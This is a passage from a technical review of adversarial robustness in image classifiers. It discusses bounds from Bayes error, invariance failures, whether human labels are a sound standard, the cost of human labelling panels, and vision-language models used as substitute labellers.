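*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* proves that requiring robustness cannot reduce the Bayes error. The requirement in effect gives each input's label to every point in the ball around it, so points near a class boundary receive labels from both sides. The classes then overlap there, even if they didn't before. On one artificial dataset, this added overlap raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%.

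For CIFAR-10, the same paper calculates that no classifier can exceed 67.49% certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255. This is hard to reconcile with the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues measured at 8/255, because a classifier that is right throughout the larger ball is also right throughout the smaller one. The two figures could both be right only if stronger attacks would lower their classifier's accuracy by at least six more points. More likely, the limit is too low. It depends on an estimate of how probable each possible image is, made by placing a smooth bump around each sample image and adding the bumps. With 3,072 values per image, how much the bumps overlap depends heavily on their width.

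Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, examined a weaker requirement that lets a classifier change its answer on up to 10% of the ball. This raised the calculated limit on accuracy by more than 27 points on the image datasets. One trained CIFAR-10 classifier met the weaker requirement on 90.77% of images at 2/255. So even in their account, most of the loss comes from requiring the same answer at every point in the ball, and only a small part comes from uncertainty about the photographs.

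Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual radius of 0.031. Balls of that radius around training images with different labels therefore don't overlap, so a classifier could in principle have perfect robust accuracy on these images. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) likewise finds no unavoidable error on CIFAR-10 samples until the radius reaches about 0.2.

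Yang and colleagues point out that they measured a finite sample, and that images of different classes could lie closer together among all possible photographs. But such pairs must be rare if none turned up among 60,000 images. Overlap between the labelled images therefore can't explain a ceiling of 90% on this test set. The deceptive images don't contradict this result, because they lie between the photographs, where the dataset contains no labels.

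Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected many human labels for each unaltered CIFAR-10 test image and found that people disagreed about over a third of the images. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used these labels to give each image an uncertainty score: one minus the share of people who chose the original label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label. If 70% say "horse" and 30% say "deer" for a picture labelled "horse", the score is 0.6. The score averaged below 0.1 over all test images, but between 0.17 and 0.23 over the images that leading robust classifiers got wrong.

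Zhang and Evans then estimated the highest possible robust accuracy at 8/255 for classifiers whose errors fall on images at least this uncertain. The limit was about 82% for classifiers with a clean error of 8% or more, compared with 90% without the human labels. Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier has a clean error of 6.32%, so this limit doesn't apply to it.

But highly uncertain photographs account for few failures. When Zhang and Evans let one classifier skip the most uncertain 2% of test images, its robust accuracy rose only from 59.5% to 60.4%. By those figures, about 170 of its roughly 4,050 failures were on the skipped images.

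Bartoldson and colleagues' results suggest how much each explanation contributes. On average, the three people mislabelled about 950 of the 2,629 attacked images. They mislabelled roughly 300 to 400 of the unaltered copies, depending on whether the reported 25% fall in accuracy is in percentage points or relative. So of the 9.5 points between the human estimate and 100%, three or four reflect photographs that were already hard to read, and about six appear only after the attack.

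## Classifiers that miss changes people notice

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people only images that had changed the classifier's answer, so their study could not reveal invariance failures, in which the classifier keeps its answer even though the human label has changed. Other researchers have searched for these failures directly.

### Invariance in ordinary networks

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that drastic changes to an image can leave a network's answer unchanged when the network has no defence against attacks. They built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, turning any set of final values into an image. Only 1,000 of those values, one per class, affect the classifier's answer. They combined these 1,000 values from one photograph with the remaining values from another and ran the network backwards.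 The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first photograph. A gradient-based search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards.

These experiments put no limit on the size of the change. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attack is then trivial, since an attacker can start from an 8 and submit any unaltered digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. Without a limit, the same image can count as either kind of failure. If people see a deer and the classifier returns "horse", the image is a sensitivity failure if the attacker started from a deer and an invariance failure if the attacker started from a horse.

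The starting point matters when researchers test a classifier. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two nested spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier uses a point's distance to the centre to decide which sphere the point lies on, but it ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It still gets nearly every test point right.

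An attacker can take a point on the inner sphere and stretch the coordinates the classifier ignores until the point lies on the outer sphere. The classifier still predicts "inner", which is an invariance failure. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the coordinates the classifier uses, and stretch the ignored ones to keep the point on that sphere. The prediction then changes to "inner", which is a sensitivity failure. Neither attack works from the other sphere, so a test that checks only for changed predictions would detect no failures on the inner sphere.

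### Why no radius prevents both failures

Tramèr and colleagues derive a trade-off from the mismatch between norms and human labels. With *c*(*x*) again the oracle's label and ⊥ its answer when it cannot tell, the smallest label-changing perturbation of an image *x* has size

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\delta\| : c(x+\delta)\notin\{c(x),\bot\}\}.$$

Suppose *x* is an image of a horse. The nearest image of another class is a deer at distance 5, so *ε*\*(*x*) is 5, and another image that people still call a horse lies at distance 8. If the trainer chooses a radius of 4, the training objective does not stop the classifier from mislabelling the horse at distance 8. A radius of 8 covers that horse but also includes the deer, so a classifier with perfect robust accuracy must label the deer a horse.

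A small radius allows sensitivity failures but does not force them, whereas a classifier can get a perfect score at a radius above *ε*\*(*x*) only by making an invariance failure. The trade-off therefore limits what training on norm balls can achieve, but it does not rule out a classifier that agrees with people on all these images.

Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, changing the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. A random change of the same size is imperceptible. They expect the same problem in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change. However, 19 is about six times the radius of 3 that researchers have used for ImageNet.

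### Making digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST. For the ℓ0 norm, they searched for the fewest pixels that would turn one digit into another:

1. Start from a test image, such as an 8, and collect the training images of all other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those images slightly, which should not change the digit that people see.
3. Pick the version closest to the 8, which in one example is a 3.
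4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and sort these pixels into clusters.
5. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8, and use a generative network to pick a result that looks like a 3.

Steps 4 and 5 remove changes that do not help turn the 8 into a 3, which halves the number of altered pixels on average. The successful images differed from the originals in an average of 25.9 of their 784 pixels.

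The ℓ∞ attack is simpler. It picks a suitable target digit, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1, and moves each pixel towards the target by at most ε. When ε is 0.4, a black pixel can rise from 0 to 0.4 and a white one can fall from 1 to 0.6, which is enough to draw a grey stroke and fade an existing one. A member of the team also altered 50 random test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

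Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on a new digit.

| Attack | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| ℓ0, automated | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, automated | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, automated | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. The gap between 37% and 88% shows how much an automated search can miss, so a low success rate for such a search is weak evidence that a norm ball contains no label-changing perturbations.

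Two of the automated figures may be too high. For the ℓ0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues count 55 images with a new label, 34 with the original label and 18 without a consensus, a total of 107 for a set of 100 images. The same team's earlier paper on the experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), gives 48, 34 and 18. It also gives 14 relabelled images for the ℓ∞ attack at 0.3, although its table lists 21%. The higher figures may include images for which the new digit was the most common answer but received less than 70% of the answers.

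### Robust and undefended classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues tested an undefended network and five robust classifiers on the relabelled digits. The table compares each classifier's usual robust accuracy, scored against the original labels, with how often it agreed with people on the relabelled digits. ABS compares an image with digits it can generate, and Binary-ABS first turns every pixel black or white.

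| Classifier | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 of 25 | Agreement with people, ℓ0 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% |

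The undefended network had zero robust accuracy but matched people's changed labels most often, while the classifier with the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy matched none of them. The last column is based on only 21 images, so 33% is seven images. The comparison also depends on the choice of undefended network. The one in the 2019 paper matched people's labels on 54% of the ℓ0 images, slightly less often than ABS, and on none of the ℓ∞ images.

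Better evidence comes from networks that differ only in their training radius. Tramèr and colleagues trained such networks at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, and those trained at larger radii agreed with people less often. The network trained at 0.2 had only 6% robust accuracy at 0.3, but it missed more label changes of size 0.3 and above than an undefended network did. Training had made it less sensitive to real changes well outside its own ball without making it robust there.

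Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 paper shows how a simple defence produces this kind of invariance. Suppose a classifier turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black before classifying the digit. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changes smaller than 0.5 rarely affect the answer, and the classifier has high ℓ∞ robust accuracy. But it also erases a grey stroke at 0.4, which a person can easily see. Adding such strokes can make a 1 look like a 4 to people, while the thresholded image remains exactly the same 1.

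### A correct proof and the wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues tested a certified classifier from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019). The method calculates the range of values each pixel can take within the ball, then the resulting range for every value inside the network, layer by layer. Suppose the score for "3" exceeds the score for "5" by 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is a white pixel and *b* a black one. At a radius of 0.4, *a* is at least 0.6 and *b* is at most 0.4, so the difference is at least 0.8 and no permitted change can make "5" score higher. The image counts towards certified accuracy if the original label stays ahead of all nine others.

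The classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the 100 automated examples of that size, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the 50 hand-made examples, it agreed with people on 12%, about as often as random guessing would. A classifier that always returned the original label would also agree with people on 63% and 12%, because people had relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

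The proof is still valid, but it covers only the classifier's answers. The 87% would be accuracy under attack only if the original label stayed correct throughout the ball, and the human study shows that it often doesn't.

If 88% of test images have a label-changing perturbation within 0.4, a classifier that agrees with people can have a certified accuracy of at most 12%. A classifier with 87% certified accuracy must then have an invariance failure in the balls around at least 75% of the test images (87 + 88 − 100). At a radius of 0.3, where Zhang, Chen and colleagues reached about 93% certified accuracy and people relabelled 26% of the hand-made digits, the same calculation gives at least 19%. These are rough estimates because they rest on 50 edited images at each radius.

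### Features that are too robust

MNIST classifiers can ignore changes that matter to people and still do well on ordinary test images. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to how the dataset was prepared. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, so the images that would expose the invariance are missing from both the training and test sets.

A classifier can then rely on patterns that hold in the dataset but not in handwriting generally. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and no ℓ∞ change of 0.4 affects it much. Outside MNIST, it is presumably a poor sign of an 8. Tramèr and colleagues call such patterns overly robust features.

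They study the effect in an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has three kinds of feature:

- *x*₁ is +½ or −½, and its sign alone determines the oracle's label.
- *x*₂ is +1 or −1. It is nearly unrelated to the label in general but almost always matches it in the curated dataset.
- The remaining *d* features are noisy, and each leans only slightly towards the correct class.

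Curation has two consequences in this model. A standard classifier that combines many of the faint features is accurate but fragile, because an attacker can shift them all at once by an amount that shrinks as 1/√*d*. A classifier that uses only *x*₂ is too insensitive. If *x*₂ matches the label in 99% of the dataset, the classifier's robust accuracy is about 99% even at a radius of 0.99. But any change slightly larger than ½ can flip *x*₁, and with it the correct label, while *x*₂ stays the same. An attacker can therefore make this classifier disagree with the oracle on every input it originally labelled correctly.

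The derivation of the first consequence has a gap. Tramèr and colleagues add random labelling errors so that *x*₁ doesn't predict the dataset's labels perfectly, but *x*₁ on its own is still the best possible predictor, and a classifier that uses only *x*₁ is not fragile. The result instead requires *x*₁ to be hard to learn, which they mention as an alternative in a footnote. The second consequence does not depend on this, and it is the one that explains the MNIST results.

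### Training against invariance

Under this model, adding training images that break the misleading patterns should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks on digits that an attacker had first rotated and shifted, then altered within an ℓ∞ ball. This made high robust accuracy at large radii harder to reach, as expected if some of those balls contain other digits. The networks agreed with people on the relabelled digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts. Even with the rotations and shifts, networks trained at large radii agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

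In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers directly on label-changing images. They generated 500 of these images with Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm and asked ten people to label them. They tested on 100 of the hand-made digits and 100 ordinary PGD attacks at a radius of 0.3.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Agreement on hand-made digits |
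|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then label-changing images | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the two kinds one after the other undid much of the robustness to PGD. Training on both together worked better, but it lost about ten points under PGD and gained 13 on the hand-made digits. Rauter and colleagues calculate that this compromise is the best of their options only if between 43% and 90% of attacks are label-changing.

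Human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues used the generating algorithm's labels instead, the standard network's clean accuracy fell to 7.9%. Their results also varied between training steps, and at one step the joint method reached 87% and 76%. That suggests the two aims conflict less than the table implies, though choosing the best step by its test results makes any method look better.

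Collecting human labels during training is impractical for larger datasets. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, try to do without them on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, where they judge that some attacks alter what people see and others don't. Their method, oracle-aligned adversarial training, works like ordinary adversarial training up to 12/255. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of attack:

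- One attack tries to fool the network while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. The network learns to give these images the same answer as the original, on the assumption that people would too.
- The other attack has no such restriction and may change what people see. For these images, the network learns a blend of its answers to the original and to a more strongly attacked copy.

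Suppose the network gives a picture of a frog a 90% probability of "frog" and 5% of "deer", and gives the strongly attacked copy 30% and 60%. With three-quarters of the weight on the original, the training target becomes 75% "frog" and about 19% "deer", whereas ordinary adversarial training would use a target of 100% "frog".

On a large network, Addepalli and colleagues' method had a clean accuracy of about 85%, the same as the best earlier method they compared. Robust accuracy rose from 56.17% to 58.04% at 8/255, and from 30.87% to 35.31% at 16/255 under two gradient-free attacks. The researchers chose these attacks because they tend to leave the visible class unchanged.

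These scores all use the original labels, so they don't show that the network changes its prediction when the true label changes. Training uses the network's own predictions in place of human judgments, so if the network already ignores a change, its training target does too. Addepalli and colleagues also treat changes of 8/255 as imperceptible, but participants in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* usually detected them.

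One of their comparisons does show the trade-off. Removing both special treatments from a smaller network raised its robust accuracy at 16/255 under a strong gradient attack from 22.73% to 24.93%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 80.24% to 77.16%. They also observed that attacks change the visible class of low-contrast images at smaller radii than they do for high-contrast images, which is another reason to let the radius depend on the image.

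### From digits to photographs

A radius of 0.4 on MNIST is 102 steps out of 255, almost 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision dataset where anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expected other datasets to show the same trade-off once classifiers became robust enough. The derivation also applies to photographs, but it shows that invariance failures are unavoidable only where a ball contains a label-changing perturbation. Bartoldson and colleagues found some such balls on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

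Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for such images without limiting the size of the change. Their algorithm moves a photograph of a goose towards one of a terrier in small steps, leaving out the part of each step that would lower the network's confidence in "goose". The final image looks like the terrier, but the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence. This worked on ordinary ImageNet networks and on networks trained to be robust at 4/255.

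Whether adversarial training made the problem worse depends on the measure. It helped when measured by the largest difference in any pixel value between the final image and the real terrier photograph. For an ordinary ResNet-50, that difference averaged 0.046, or about 12/255, so the final image was much like an ordinary adversarial example made from the terrier. For the robust ResNet-50, it averaged 0.746, and traces of the goose sometimes remained visible.

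Balasubramanian and colleagues also blended each starting photograph with pairs of its final images and measured the network's average confidence in the original class. They did not ask people what the blends showed. Adversarial training raised the average confidence from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50, which they take as evidence of greater invariance, but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for another network, DeiT-S.

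Borji asked only five people about heavily altered CIFAR-10 images. At an ℓ2 distance of 16, they named the original class 8% of the time and answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time, while the network kept its original prediction with high confidence. An adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy was just as easy to attack this way. Since people mostly could not identify the images, few of these cases count as invariance failures.

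Other evidence suggests that training at small radii can bring a network's invariances closer to people's. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested how well people could classify photographs from 12 ImageNet categories that had been altered as far as possible without changing a network's response. People did better on the images made for a robust ResNet-50 than on those made for a standard one, but they still did not recognise all of them. Reznik and colleagues found that robust ImageNet classifiers predicted the answers of 60 participants less well than the majority answers of other participants did. The MNIST result that robust training makes classifiers miss more of what people see therefore does not hold for photographs in general.

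## Whether human judgement is a fit standard

Human labels can expose a classifier that ignores a real change, but people's answers depend on who is looking, for how long, and which answers they can give. The human scores in *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, come from 19 university students who sat in a dark room, saw each image for 2.5 seconds, chose among 16 classes and earned bonuses for doing well. People also differ from one another, and *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images close to the borders between a network's classes to find ones that different people see as different things.

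Attacks designed for networks can also influence people. Some only sway people's choice between two options, while others lead people to give the image a new label. Only a new label affects a classifier's score when it is judged against human labels.

### Bias after a brief glimpse

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. They also gave each network a filter that blurs the edges of the picture, as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashing patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

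People made more mistakes on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Any visible noise might have that effect, so Elsayed and colleagues added two controls. In one, they flipped the change upside down before adding it to the picture, and most people then made fewer mistakes. In the other, they altered a picture of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" and asked people to choose between "cat" and "dog". People chose the targeted animal more than half the time, which noise alone would not explain.

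The effect was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment of the same design, also with 38 people, and estimates that the attack raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. When 50 other people could look at the cats and dogs for as long as they liked, they made mistakes on 13.5% of attacked pictures and 8.9% of controls. The attack therefore biased people's forced choices, but most answers still matched the original label.

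### Smaller changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested changes of 2 to 16 steps, a range that includes the usual leaderboard limits. They showed people two copies of the same picture, for example an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck, and could look for as long as they wanted before choosing.

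With changes of only 2 steps, the 389 participants chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. The human bias was tiny but statistically reliable, and it changed with the question asked, so people weren't simply picking the more distorted copy.

When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to label single attacked images, they made relatively few errors, even at 16 steps. The effect is again a bias in a forced choice, and it does not change the label people usually give the image.

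### Changes that make people relabel an image

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarial attacks to change how people labelled images. They recruited 119 people online, showed them each image for 200 milliseconds and let them choose among nine kinds of animal. Attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 hardly affected people's answers, but when the attacks were made on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 size of 30, about 90% of answers no longer named the original animal.

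Participants had no "can't tell" button, so some of those answers may have been guesses. But when the attack targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing, so guesses can't account for most of those choices. Viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, though no one had unlimited time to study an image.

A change of ℓ2 size 30 is small compared with the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures, and random noise of that size doesn't change what people see. But it is far outside the usual norm balls. Spread evenly, a change of that size shifts each colour value by about 20 steps, while shifting every value by 4 steps gives an ℓ2 size of about 6. Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed a change about twice as large as a robust network did for their answers to shift to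 the same degree. Changes between those two sizes can alter the network's answer while most people keep theirs.

### Guessing what a machine would say

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could guess the label a network had given an image. They mostly used images that attackers had built from scratch, such as a golden blob that a network confidently labels "bagel". When people chose between the network's label and a random alternative, they picked the network's label 74% of the time. With all 48 labels on the screen, 88% of people matched the network more often than chance would predict, as did 90% when they were simply asked to say what the image was.

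These percentages are shares of people, not of answers. In a reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (eLife, 2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data and found that people matched the machine on only about 10% of images when they had 48 labels to choose from, compared with 2% by chance. None of the 335 people in those two experiments matched it on half the images or more. By the original measure, random guessing would have scored about 45%, because two matches out of 48 were enough to count as agreement.

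Dujmović and colleagues also changed the alternative labels that people could choose. For an image with a glowing orange curve that the network labelled "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which fit the curve equally well. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. People had apparently used simple features such as colour to rule out labels that didn't fit.

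Firestone defended the original 2019 paper in the reviews that eLife published with the reply by Dujmović and colleagues. The paper was written to refute earlier researchers' claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Firestone argued that if 95% of dieters lose some weight, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, even if the average loss is small. Both sides can be right, since the 2019 paper measured whether people see any resemblance and the reply measured how much they see.

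Neither result shows that people relabel attacked photographs. Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* it, as when a cloud looks like a dog. In their experiment with altered handwritten digits, people had to name a digit other than the original, and they matched the network's answer 16% of the time, against 11% by chance. A person can guess that a machine would call a digit a 7 while still seeing it as a 4.

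### When people are fooled

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a bird until most people label it "dog". If human judgement is the standard, a classifier that still outputs "bird" is wrong. But the alteration may have fooled people, in which case the classifier should be scored as correct. Deciding whether people were fooled requires a standard for the correct label that doesn't depend on their answers.

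Elsayed and colleagues could check hurried answers against unhurried ones, but they add that researchers who fool people without a time limit will need "a better ground truth signal than visual labeling by humans".

The difficulty arises for the relabelled animals in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, but not for small biases like those Veerabadran and colleagues measured, which leave the majority label unchanged. Defenders of the human standard can set stricter rules for collecting labels or turn to outside facts. An optical illusion, an ambiguous drawing and a medical scan show how much each remedy helps.

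One possible standard is the majority label of people with unlimited time. This removes mistakes caused by haste, and it might restore "bird" in some of the animal pictures, although nobody has tested that. It doesn't help with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal, however long people stare, because one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails. For the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, a 52% majority would decide the label even though people were almost evenly split. A majority of doctors can also miss a tumour that a scan shows poorly or not at all.

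One option is to exclude images on which people are unsure. This is right for the duck-rabbit, because neither answer is a mistake. It doesn't help with the illusion or with a scan that doctors misread, because in both cases people are confident but wrong. It also lets the classifier give any answer on the excluded images without lowering its score.

Facts should be the standard where they exist. Measuring with a ruler settles the illusion. No fact settles the duck-rabbit, apart from whatever the artist intended. For the altered bird, the fact would be which animal was photographed, and that gives the original label. Whether that label is the right one depends on the task, as it did for the photographed stop sign and the edited upload.

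Medical studies often test human judgement instead of using it as the standard. *Deep Neural Networks Improve Radiologists’ Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* had 14 readers, most of them radiologists, and a network estimate the chance of cancer in the same mammograms, then compared both sets of estimates with labels of malignant or benign disease. But such labels are often missing. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, where ten radiologists read blurred mammograms, only 418 of the 1,440 breasts had a biopsy result.

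An attack on a scan can also make the image contradict the patient's real diagnosis. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, trained networks to erase cancerous tissue from mammograms or insert it into healthy ones. They tested a cancer detector by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen cancer image higher than a cancer-free one. The AUC was 0.82 on the real images, and 0.94 on the altered images when the researchers swapped every label to match the new appearance. The same outputs would have an AUC of 0.06 if scored against the patients' real diagnoses.

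The detector therefore does very well or very badly depending on the standard. A hospital needs the right diagnosis, so for a hospital the detector has failed, although it may have read the altered image correctly. If the attacker has removed every trace of a tumour, no classifier could find it from the image alone, and the only useful output is a warning that someone has tampered with the scan.

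Zhou and colleagues asked five breast-imaging specialists to pick out the fakes, and each specialist caught between 29% and 71% of them. The specialists didn't give diagnoses, so the study doesn't show how many cancers they would have missed.

Human judgement is a sound standard when the question is what a picture shows and people who have time to look agree on the answer. If the question is about something outside the picture, human labels are evidence, but a measurement or a diagnosis can overrule them.

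### How many people a verdict needs

Suppose some people see a deer in an attacked image and everyone else sees a horse. The table gives the chance that most of a randomly chosen panel will say "deer", if each person answers independently.

| Share of people who see a deer | 3 people | 5 people | 11 people | 21 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 59% | 63% | 68% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% | 97% |
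| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Three people are enough to find the majority label when nearly everyone agrees, but too few to show that nearly everyone agrees. If only 70% of people see a deer in an image, all three members of a panel will say "deer" about 34% of the time. A rule that leaves out uncertain images therefore needs larger panels than a simple majority vote.

In research on other kinds of labelling, estimates of how many ratings each item needs vary widely. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) simulated comparisons between two models, using data such as ratings of toxic comments. It found that 5 to 10 ratings per item were often too few, and that with a fixed budget it can be better to collect as many as 100 ratings on fewer items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level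 Annotator Modeling* (2026) took each rater's habits into account, which raised the best number of ratings per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) measured how polarised raters are and found little improvement beyond 20 raters per item.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion for ranking systems. With a fixed budget, its rankings were more stable when one person rated each of many items than when two people rated half as many. One label per image may likewise be enough to estimate an average over thousands of images, but it can't show whether people agree about any particular image. People also probably agree more about animals than about offensive comments, so these numbers don't apply directly to image labels.

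### What a careful study costs

*SCOOTER* sets out a full protocol for online studies, though it tests whether people notice an alteration rather than how they label the image. Participants first pass tests of colour vision and comprehension. They then rate 50 real and 50 altered images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", with six more images to check their attention. This takes about 18 minutes. Of the 599 people invited to the six studies, 346 gave usable answers.

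*SCOOTER* also requires evidence that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by no more than 0.2 points, because a small study that finds no difference hasn't shown that the images look the same. None of the six attacks met this requirement.

About 50 participants per attack give a reliable average, at a cost of around £215. Their ratings give much less information about individual images. The six studies collected 17,300 ratings of 6,924 altered images, or about 2.5 per image.

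At the same price of about 4.3 pence per rating, 21 labels for each of the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set would cost around £9,000, and three labels each would cost around £1,300. This must be paid again for every new classifier. Labelling a random sample of 500 images with 21 people each would cost about £450, but it would estimate a score near 74% only to within about four points, and neighbouring classifiers on a leaderboard often differ by less than that.

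### Models as substitute labellers

A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, is far cheaper than human raters. *SCOOTER* estimates that GPT-4o could rate 2,966 altered images for $4.90, compared with about $293 for the human study. GPT-4o rated 96% of real images as real, and for four of the attacks it rated between 89% and 95% of the altered images as modified. It was least reliable where human judgement would have been most useful, on the attack that people found hardest to detect. It rated only 29% of those images as modified and on average rated them as real, while people on average rated them as modified.

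Results on labels are mixed too. *DifFRACT* (2026) used a vision-language model to answer questions about generated images. In four of five experiments with three human annotators, the model agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But it matched a single annotator only 63% of the time on whether a reflection had disappeared. GPT-4 gave the original label much less often than people did on the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues collected.

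An attacker can also target a model that substitutes for human judgement. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) reports attacks that make Qwen3-VL describe a different picture after changes of at most 4/255. If a benchmark used such a model to label images, it would count the classifier's wrong answer as correct whenever an attack fooled both in the same way.

Researchers can check a model against human annotators before relying on it to replace them. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test for this purpose, recommends at least 100 items and uses three human labels for each in its experiments. At *SCOOTER*'s prices, 300 labels would cost about £13. The items would have to include attacked images, since agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of how the model behaves under attack.

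## Strong adversarial robustness as the goal

Ma and Ying's proposed goal for classifiers relies on human judgement only where people are sure of the answer. To have strong adversarial robustness, a classifier must agree with the source of correct labels on every input that the source labels with confidence. It may give any answer on the other inputs.

### Data, teacher and student

Ma and Ying divide machine learning into three parts: a data generator that supplies inputs, a teacher that labels them correctly, and a student, which is the classifier trained on the result. Researchers more often treat an image and its label as a single draw from one source. The separation matters because a teacher can label inputs that the data generator would never produce. For example, a person can say what an altered image of a horse looks like, even though no camera took that picture.

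The teacher can also answer *U*, for unsure, and the inputs that get this answer form the unsure set. With *T* for the teacher and *S* for the student, strong adversarial robustness requires

$$S(x)=T(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ with } T(x)\neq U.$$

An adversarial example is then any input on which the teacher is confident and the student gives a different label. The input does not have to be a modified photograph, so the definition requires no original label or radius.

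The teacher is usually a person, but it can be a physical process or another network. Ma and Ying give the example of a network that outputs *A* when its estimated probability of *A* is above 99%, *B* when that probability is below 1%, and *U* otherwise. The virtual machine that opens PDF files to see whether they are malicious would also qualify. A biopsy would not, because a teacher must label the input itself, and patients with identical scans can have different diagnoses.

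Someone still has to decide how sure a teacher must be. For a panel of people, the rule might be 90% agreement. A stricter rule leaves the teacher unsure about more images, which makes the goal easier to reach. If no image met the rule, every student would be strongly robust.

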